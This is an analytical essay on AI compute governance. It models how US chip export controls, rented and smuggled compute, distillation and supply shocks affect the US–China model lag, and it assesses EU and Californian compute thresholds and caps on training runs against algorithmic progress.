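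Nvidia's accounts give a rough check on the reported 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 H200s. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion at the same price, so most of them cannot have been in that quarter's sales. Nvidia may have booked them in another quarter or may still own them, or the sources may have overstated the number. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped these shipments, but didn't explain why.

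Legal imports cannot exceed the smallest of three quantities:

legal imports = min(American allowance, Chinese allowance, orders)

While Beijing's allowance is the smallest, changing the American one doesn't affect imports. The January rule therefore probably did little for Chinese capability in 2026, and ending H200 shipments takes little away unless Beijing was about to let in the stockpiled chips. Forecasting the effect of an American chip rule therefore also requires forecasting Chinese policy. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But Beijing also held back most of the H200s after Washington had agreed to sell them, even though the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, which counts against his reading.

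### Rented, smuggled and home-made chips

Chinese developers have other sources of compute:

compute available = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips + compute rented abroad

Controlling one term can push buyers towards the others. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500s, less powerful graphics cards that comply with export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. A model that tracked only the H200 would miss that order.

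Renting was probably a much larger source of computing power for Chinese companies than the H200. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that these companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared free to rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China.

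BIS moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of chip speed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule applies worldwide and can cover chips already installed if a data centre starts using them to provide such access. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, while a large training cluster has a hundred thousand chips or more.

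The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Licensed Hopper sales at the October quarter's rate would total less than $10 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, and some of the sales lost there would have been to customers with no link to China. Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other buyers were waiting for chips.

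Smuggling is harder to measure. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. Blackwell exports to China are illegal, but the patterns do not show whether the chips were smuggled or rented in Indonesia. In late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year before. Demand had grown, and smugglers evidently could not meet it.

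Domestic chip output depends on more than one input. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because the United States had restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that each chip needs. Each chip uses two dies, so a forecast based on dies alone would have predicted up to 750,000 chips, which by this estimate is too high by a factor of 2.5 or more.

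### How many months a chip gap is worth

IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had in March 2026, and that 100,000 could serve more than 800 million users a month. McGuire writes that Chinese laboratories would close the gap with leading American models, but he doesn't say by how much. Neither analysis estimates how much the added compute would improve AI capabilities.

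Suppose compute drives all progress. The leader's compute grows by a factor G every year, and the follower always has 1/k as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level after L years, when G^L = k, so

L = ln k / ln G

For a tenfold gap and fivefold yearly growth, L is ln 10 / ln 5 = 2.30/1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. With McGuire's yearly growth factor of 4.2 for frontier training runs since 2018, L would be about 19 months.

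The formula also holds when better methods come from experiments, provided each developer has to find its own. In the long-run model of Whitfill and colleagues, the efficiency of a developer's methods rises with its experiment compute to the power λ/β. The follower's methods are then worse by a factor of k^(λ/β), but the leader's methods also improve faster by the same exponent, which cancels out. If the follower can copy a fraction *c* of the difference in methods, the lag becomes

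L = (ln k / ln G) × (1 + (1 − c)·λ/β) / (1 + λ/β)

The table uses fivefold growth and their estimate of 0.95 for λ/β.

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Lag with no copying | Lag with half copied | Lag with all copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 6 times | 13 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| 25 times | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |

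Copying can halve the lag but cannot remove it, because the follower still trains on less compute.

By the same arithmetic, if H200 exports multiply China's compute by *m*, the lag shortens by ln m / ln G years, or by a little over half of that if Chinese developers already copy all the methods. The starting stock has to be a guess. Suppose that without H200 exports Chinese developers would have had compute equivalent to 1.07 million H200s in 2026, three times the IAPS baseline.

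| H200s that Chinese developers install | Rise in China's compute | Lag shortens by, with no copying | Lag shortens by, with all methods copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 3.8 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| 890,000 | 1.8 times | 4.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 100,000 | 1.09 times | 3 weeks | 10 days |

In this calculation, exports at the cap would have shortened the lag by a few months, and actual deliveries shortened it by a few weeks at most. If the 250% applied to China's whole stock, exports at the cap would shorten the lag by 9 months without copying and 5 months with it.

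The effect also depends on how developers use the chips. CNA cites a report that Beijing wanted companies to use their H200s for training and to run finished models on Chinese processors. If training and experiments used only a third of the existing compute, adding 100,000 H200s to that third would increase it by 28%. The lag would then shorten by nearly two months without copying, or one month with it.

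### Why Chinese models are closer than the chips suggest

Measured lags are mostly shorter than 17 months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, with closed frontier models. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute's July 2026 result was a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

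These figures change as companies release models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models four months behind closed ones since January 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index. The frontier on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points would normally take about seven months. The frontier evidently rose faster than its trend during the period, and a gap that is stable in months can widen in points.

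Comparing the measured lag with the formula requires a value for k, which no laboratory publishes. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in data centres as their Chinese counterparts. At that ratio, the formula gives a lag of 14.5 months if Chinese developers copy no methods and about 7.5 months if they copy all of them. The second figure is close to Epoch AI's average lag, but spending is a rough proxy for laboratory compute. It leaves out rented chips, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Published methods could account for much of the copying.

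The lag could also be shorter if laboratories use their chips differently. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses half to serve users, while a Chinese laboratory has 10 units and uses only a fifth for this because other companies host its open models. The American laboratory then has 50 units for research and training, and the Chinese one has 8. The gap that matters for capability is therefore 6.25-fold rather than tenfold, and the lag falls from 17 months to about 14, or to 7 if the Chinese laboratory copies all methods. If Chinese laboratories protect their research, a rule that cuts their chip supply would first reduce the compute available to serve users. The research institute RAND argued in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the main American advantage is total computing capacity, which determines how widely an economy can use AI even when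 benchmark scores converge.

Distillation is a more direct form of copying, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models this way. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected campaigns, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the capabilities of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture.

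*미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, cites a source who said DeepSeek staff expected their lag behind the best American models to grow from between three and six months to nine months if American companies completely blocked distillation. By this estimate, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, but its size is plausible compared with the lags in the table.

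Distillation also makes chips matter less, since a developer that can train on a leader's answers needs fewer experiments of its own. The effect of a chip control should therefore grow as American companies get better at blocking distillation. A coefficient estimated on data from 2023 to 2025, when distillation was easier, would probably be too small for 2027.

The effect of the November chip rule is hard to isolate because Anthropic and OpenAI had been tightening their defences against distillation since September. Partly for that reason, Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was already late when the rule arrived. A comparison of release dates before and after 19 November would attribute the delays from both causes to chips.

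The Business Times also reports an internal forecast at Moonshot, which rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. The company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. If each release still brought the same gain in capability, a 12-month interval would halve Moonshot's rate of progress. A follower whose capability grows at a fraction *f* of the leader's rate falls further behind by 1 − *f* years every year, so at half speed a seven-month lag would become 13 months after one year and 19 after two. That is much more serious than a single six-month delay, but the forecast assumes a complete cut-off, and Moonshot was already looking for compute in Europe. The rule applies there too, though suppliers can apply for licences.

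A complete cut-off would leave Chinese developers with only their existing chips and whatever domestic factories could make. Even on McGuire's highest assumptions, the ratio of Huawei's output of computing power to Nvidia's falls from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Entering those shares in the formula as k = 20 and k = 50 gives lags of 22 and 29 months, or 11 and 15 months with copied methods. These lags are upper estimates because Nvidia sells to the whole world and older chips would keep working. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast a lag of up to nine months in late November, mainly because of distillation defences.

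### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that chip export controls lead the target country to build its own chip industry, which will make the controls useless. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, calls the Biden administration's controls largely a failure and argues that losing the whole Chinese market does more harm than the sales would. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* points to the $30.9 billion that Chinese buyers spent on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, which it considers deliberate stockpiling before further restrictions. When the first H200s reached China in August 2026, James judged that they had come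 too late because domestic chips were already taking the market.

Supporters of the controls answer that Chinese chips are not catching up. According to Hudson Institute testimony from 2026, Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags an Nvidia chip from 2022. American and allied controls prevent SMIC, the mainland manufacturer that Huawei depends on, from buying the best chipmaking machines. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that the controls have given the United States a commanding lead in important respects but that nobody can be sure it will last.

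A compute model can include the critics' argument by letting domestic output grow faster under controls. Suppose that in the starting year China can make one unit of compute and import three, roughly the proportions of McGuire's middle case with large H200 sales. Without controls, domestic output doubles and imports grow by 50% each year. With controls, imports are zero and domestic output more than doubles each year. The table gives the year, counting the starting year as zero, when Chinese supply under controls overtakes supply without them.

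| Yearly growth of domestic output under controls | Yearly supply overtakes | Accumulated supply overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (no response) | never | never |
| 2.2 times | year 6 | year 7 |
| 2.5 times | year 4 | year 5 |
| 3 times | year 3 | year 3 |

A large response defeats the control within three years, but a small one matters only after many years. The right policy therefore depends on when the capability matters. A government that expects decisive AI systems by 2029 might accept a control that backfires in 2033.

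The H200 case gives some evidence about how strongly China's domestic chip programme responds to American controls. If the controls were the main reason for the programme, permission to buy good American chips should have weakened it. Beijing instead restricted the imports and kept directing companies to Chinese processors, so the programme would probably have continued with or without H200 sales in 2026. This favours the upper rows of the table for a government deciding what to allow now. The critics may still be right about the past, because the 2022 controls may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American supply. If so, later permission would not reverse the effect, and a model would need a term for past controls as well as present ones.

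Controls on chips and on chipmaking machines also need separate terms, because blocking chips gives Chinese factories more customers, while blocking machines limits what those factories can make. After BIS restricted rented compute, Alibaba's chief executive said that domestic chips would support its training, but SMIC's capacity remained the bottleneck. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI further. The calculations above are consistent with this, because a follower still progresses however long its lag. Its rate of progress depends a good deal on access to the machines.

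### A shock that hits every developer

A war over Taiwan, a shortage of memory chips or a lack of electricity would reduce supply for every developer. Because existing chips keep working, the growth of compute falls well before its level does. If S is the stock, F the year's deliveries and *w* the share that wears out in a year, then

next year's S = S·(1 − w) + F

The stock shrinks only if deliveries fall below what wears out.

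How soon a shock reaches developers depends on where in the supply chain it occurs. Epoch AI has estimated lead times for adding compute at different scales of spending.

| Constraint | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
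| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A rule on rented compute can take effect almost at once, but a ban on new chipmaking machines might not reduce anyone's compute for two years. If a war destroyed Taiwan's most advanced factories, replacing them would take four or five years, or longer if the builders had to train new staff.

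Epoch AI also expects lead times to slow growth without any shock. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, so investors wait longer to see whether the previous round paid off. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035. The adjustment is uncertain because xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years, and governments that want faster construction might shorten other projects too. A forecaster who assumes 2.2-fold growth would continue without a shock would count some of the slowdown from lead times as an effect of the shock.

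Suppose the industry's stock is 100 units and would otherwise grow 2.2-fold a year, but deliveries fall by 80% for two years while factories stop expanding. In the third year, deliveries return to the level they would have reached in the first year without the fall, and then grow at the old rate. The largest training run starts at 4% of the stock, and developers want to make it five times larger every year. This example ignores wear.

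| End of year | Stock without the shock | Stock with the shock | Delay in the stock | Share needed for the largest run, without the shock | Share needed with the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 220 | 124 | 9 months | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 484 | 148 | 18 months | 21% | 68% |
| 3 | 1,065 | 268 | 21 months | 47% | more than the whole stock |

The stock of compute never falls. For the first year, developers could keep the largest runs on schedule by giving them 16% of all compute, so someone tracking only the largest models might not notice the shock. By the end of the second year, the largest run would need two-thirds of the stock, leaving little for experiments and customers, and in the third year the old schedule would become impossible. Epoch AI likewise expects laboratories to keep training runs growing fivefold for only one or two years after growth in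 the stock slows. The sharpest break in the trend would therefore come after chip deliveries had started to recover.

The eventual loss of capability depends on *s*, the share of progress that comes from compute. Over the two bad years, the compute stock grows at about a quarter of its usual logarithmic rate. Without the shock, a time horizon that doubles every four months would double six times in that period. If *s* is 1, the horizon's long-run growth is proportional to that of compute, so it would double only one and a half times. If *s* is one half, it would double nearly four times. Both figures probably overstate the early loss, because past research keeps improving methods for a while.

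A memory shortage reduces the number of finished chips to what the memory supply allows, as happened at Huawei in 2025. In a power shortage, factories keep making chips that data centres cannot switch on, so compute in use is the smaller of the chips delivered and the chips that the power supply can run. When new power plants open, developers can connect the waiting chips all at once, much as they could after a pause in which chips kept accumulating. China is less exposed to a power shortage than to a chip shortage. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that chips and memory limit its compute and abundant power cannot replace them.

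A Taiwan shock would also affect American and Chinese developers unequally, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there while SMIC makes Huawei's on the mainland. Suppose American developers hold 100 units of compute and Chinese developers hold 10, and that both would normally add 120% in a year. If American deliveries fell by 80% and Chinese deliveries by 50%, the stocks after a year would be 124 and 16, and the American advantage would shrink from tenfold to under eightfold. The change is modest because most of the chips in use would date from before the shock. The advantage would keep shrinking every year until new factories opened outside Taiwan, unless the war also cut SMIC's supplies.

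## Compute thresholds and caps on training runs

Export controls and supply shocks change how many chips developers have. Rules written in FLOP leave that number unchanged and regulate only large training runs. The European and Californian thresholds impose duties on developers who carry out such runs, whereas a cap would forbid the runs.

Officials who enforce a duty threshold need to forecast how many models will cross it, which depends mainly on how much developers spend on training. Officials who set a cap on training compute need to forecast what developers will be able to build below it, which depends on algorithmic progress and is much harder to predict.

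### Who falls under a duty threshold

When a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, its provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Passing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest it by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

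The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 compute threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it outdated, according to a clause reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Act's text still gave 10^25 in late July. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

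Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds. They assumed that compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two published estimates, and that the share used to train released models would be 40%, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The table gives the cumulative number of models, with the median first and the 90% interval in brackets.

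| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The 10^26 column corresponds to California's threshold. The table does not count regulated models, since some developers release their models only in China, for example, and the European duties can also apply to companies that modify another developer's model.

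The growth in the table has a simple cause. In the historical data, models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold band of size contains about the same number of models. In the forecast that number is about 15 a year. If M is the largest run of the year and T is the threshold, then

new models above T ≈ 15 × log₁₀(M/T)

When M grows fourfold a year, log₁₀ M rises by about 0.6, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. The medians for 10^25 follow this pattern, with 22, 32, 40 and 48 new models in successive years.

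The formula can also be used to estimate the counts if the largest runs stopped growing, which could happen, since GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If M stays at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, about 25 models a year would pass 10^25 and about 10 a year would pass 10^26. Starting from the medians for 2025, the totals at the end of 2028 would be about 120 and 37. The total for 10^25, the European threshold, would still be inside Kumar and Manning's interval, but the total for 10^26 would be below their interval for that threshold. Forecasts are therefore safer for thresholds far below the frontier than for thresholds close to it.

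Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to 2017–2023, so this is weaker support than a test on years outside the fit would give.

Later counts give a better check, but only over a short period. Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and the midpoint between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. Only Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, compared with a midpoint of three or four. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 but can't rule out. Developers often disclose too little to calculate compute directly, and estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates no more than 2.2 times the threshold, so the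 count is uncertain by perhaps a third. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, which fits the 32 that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for that year.

A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), predicts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median is 24. Both groups extrapolated from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they had used different data. By 2030 Epoch AI's scenarios range from 61 to 528 models, largely because the most expensive training cluster costs $30 billion in the low scenario and $1 trillion in the high one.

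Regulators could keep the yearly number of newly covered models from rising by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. If the duties applied to every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that run, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep the regulators' workload steady. But a model dangerous enough to need oversight in 2026 would drop out of scope once another model used more than ten times its compute, so a relative threshold only makes sense if a model's danger depends on being ahead of others.

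### How long a capability stays above a cap

Now suppose that a government forbids any run above a cap, and that a dangerous capability needs more compute than the cap allows. Better methods reduce the compute needed for that capability by a factor *a* every year. After t years the developer needs

needed compute today / a^t

The capability fits under the cap when this equals the cap. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

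t = ln(needed compute / cap) / ln a

If the capability needs 10^27 FLOP today and the cap is 10^25, the gap is a factor of 100, and ln 100 is about 4.6. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60.

To get the policy effect, a forecaster has to subtract the time the developer would have needed without the cap. The table assumes that in that case training runs would start at the cap's level and quadruple every year, so the gap would close in ln 100 / (ln a + ln 4) years.

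| Yearly efficiency factor | Time with the cap | Time without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 1.9 years | 28 months |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.4 years | 13 months |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 3 months |

A cap causes less delay when methods improve faster, because growth in training compute then accounts for a smaller part of progress. The forecast also depends on the estimate of today's gap. If the capability needs ten times more compute than the forecaster thinks, the time under the cap is 2.1 years longer when *a* is 3 and about seven months longer when *a* is 60.

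The range from 3 to 60 is too wide to plan with, and at least part of it comes from differences in what people measure. An estimate can measure the compute needed to predict text equally well, which mostly reflects the first stage of training, or the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, which also reflects gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages. The two figures that Cunningham and colleagues list, three and ten a year, differ in this way.

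Estimates of progress in training efficiency also depend heavily on which models are compared. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 needed 2.8 million GPU-hours and roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B, which came out about five months earlier and needed 30.8 million on better chips. Read as a trend, that elevenfold reduction would be a factor of about 300 a year, which is implausibly fast. Most of the difference must come from the two developers and their designs, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. Any estimate based on a few striking models could likewise mistake differences between developers for progress over time.

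For a cap, the factor also has to describe progress at the scale the cap allows. Tillman's figure for progress at fixed training compute is a doubling every 13 months, or a factor of only 1.9 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would take about seven years to close.

Distillation, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the ways to stay below a threshold, also requires someone to have already trained a large model. Under a worldwide cap, developers could not distill from any model larger than those that already existed. The highest estimates are therefore probably too high for a cap that holds everywhere for many years. They may be about right for the first year or two, or for a cap in one country while others train without one.

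### Does a cap slow the search for better methods?

The formula treats *a* as fixed, but a cap strict enough to limit experiments could lower it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) collected 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP of the experiments described in the original publication and estimated the speed of the hardware.

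The innovations often took little compute to develop. The 2017 transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these still needed a lot of hardware to test. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model over many chips, used 50,000 trillion operations per second, about the speed of 50 Nvidia H100s.

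Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited either to the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

His method has errors in both directions. Published experiments leave out failed attempts and later tests of whether an idea works at scale, so the true compute requirements were higher. But researchers under a cap could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. The catalogue omits closed laboratories, covers only pretraining, and gives the transformer the same weight as a minor improvement. Since the transformer contributed far more than most of the other innovations, half of the innovations could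 account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

The requirements are also rising. For innovations with non-negligible compute, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation will need about 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and more than 10^25 FLOP from around 2030 or 2031. A cap of 10^25 FLOP on each run would therefore barely affect experiments this decade, unless experiments at large laboratories are much bigger than published ones, which they may well be.

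Sanderson and colleagues looked at how much innovations are worth as well as whether they are possible. They call an innovation compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large models, and compute-independent if it helps by a similar amount at every scale. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs for the same result

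A gain of 1 means no improvement. They first estimated gains from published results, then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given error by the number the modified model needed.

| Method | Their classification | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
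|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture-of-experts | dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

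Sparse and multi-query attention let a model relate each word to the others using less compute or memory. Rotary embeddings encode the order of words, and layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but moves data around the chip more efficiently. It cut training time from 484 to 320 minutes in the larger model, but its gain in FLOP is a factor of about 1, meaning almost no reduction.

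The experiments support the conclusion that useful methods exist at small scale, which is enough to show that a freeze on compute wouldn't stop progress. They are weaker evidence for the classification of methods as compute-dependent or compute-independent, because the two model sizes differ only by a factor of about two and training stopped far short of the roughly 600,000 steps a full run would need. Sparse attention and multi-query attention improved with size but never beat the plain model, so the evidence that they help at scale still comes from other publications. The combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by half between the two sizes. If that decline continued in larger models, these methods would help frontier models less than the published figures suggest.

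The published gains nevertheless imply that scale matters a lot. Multiplying the low ends of their ranges gives a gain of about 670 times for the compute-dependent methods (the transformer, mixture-of-experts and sparse attention) and about 2.8 times for the compute-independent ones (rotary embeddings and layer normalisation). On a logarithmic scale, the compute-independent methods account for only about a seventh of the total. The remaining share is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, although the assumption that the gains multiply is rough.

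The next table shows how much this could matter for a hundredfold gap. The last row comes from the basic model of Whitfill and colleagues, with experiment compute permanently frozen and β equal to 1. Under those assumptions, a hundredfold gain takes 99 / ln(a) years.

| What happens to algorithmic progress | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It continues at the old rate | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
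| It runs at half the old rate | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |
| It runs at a seventh of the old rate | 29 years | 18 years | 8 years |
| It rises by a fixed amount each year | 90 years | 55 years | 24 years |

A cap on the size of final training runs belongs near the top of this table, because the developer can continue its experiments and even run them on the chips it would have used for larger runs. The row for half the old rate is a crude reading of Barnett's count and would apply only under research restrictions as tight as eight H100s. The row for a seventh probably overstates the effect of any realistic cap. It would apply only if future innovations needed more scale than the cap allowed. A cap wouldn't take away the transformer or other existing discoveries, and Sanderson and colleagues place the main benefits of mixture-of-experts above about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the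 European threshold. The last row leaves out human and AI researchers, so it is best treated as an outer limit.

### Why a cap has to fall over time

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes how governments could enforce a cap on training compute. They would move large clusters into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and let rivals verify all of this. He argues that the cap works only while advanced models need clusters large enough to monitor and models that can be trained below the cap are not dangerous.

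Algorithmic progress undermines both thresholds and caps. If a dangerous model could be trained under the cap, governments have to lower the cap, and by the formula above they have to lower it by a factor of *a* each year to keep the same margin. The table starts from a cap of 10^25 FLOP and uses Barnett's figure of about 10^15 operations per second for an H100. It assumes that the chips run at full speed, though in practice they always run at least slightly slower.

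| Yearly efficiency factor | Cap after three years | Time for eight H100s to use it up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 67 days |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | under two hours |

In the last case, the cap would be about equal to the compute used for the original transformer experiments, and inspectors would have to watch almost every AI chip in the world. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible once someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. Distributed training would bring that point closer, because a developer could combine many clusters that are each too small to attract inspection.

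Barnett therefore argues that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well, especially work on general capabilities and distributed training. Verification would be difficult. He suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is conceivable only because there are so few of them now. Once AI systems can do the research, restrictions on people would achieve much less.

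The claim about a few months fits the fast end of his range better than the slow end. At a factor of 3 a year, a hundredfold margin would give governments about four years before they had to lower the cap, and a threefold margin would give them one year. At a factor of 60 a year, a threefold margin would last about three months. A government that doesn't know which rate is right could start with a larger margin, but that requires a lower cap, which forbids more harmless models.

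### Is training compute still a good proxy?

All of these calculations assume that training compute determines what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this empirically false at the frontier, because extra inference compute can now raise capability too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that adapting an existing model by fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it. Both draw on Sara Hooker's argument that fixed thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

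The objection is strong against the claim that training compute alone determines capability, but few defenders of thresholds claim that. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes thresholds that could trigger a pause, but calls them a pragmatic and indirect proxy. It recommends letting regulators revise the thresholds quickly and using capability tests to set them. *Beyond Training* itself accepts thresholds as a first filter.

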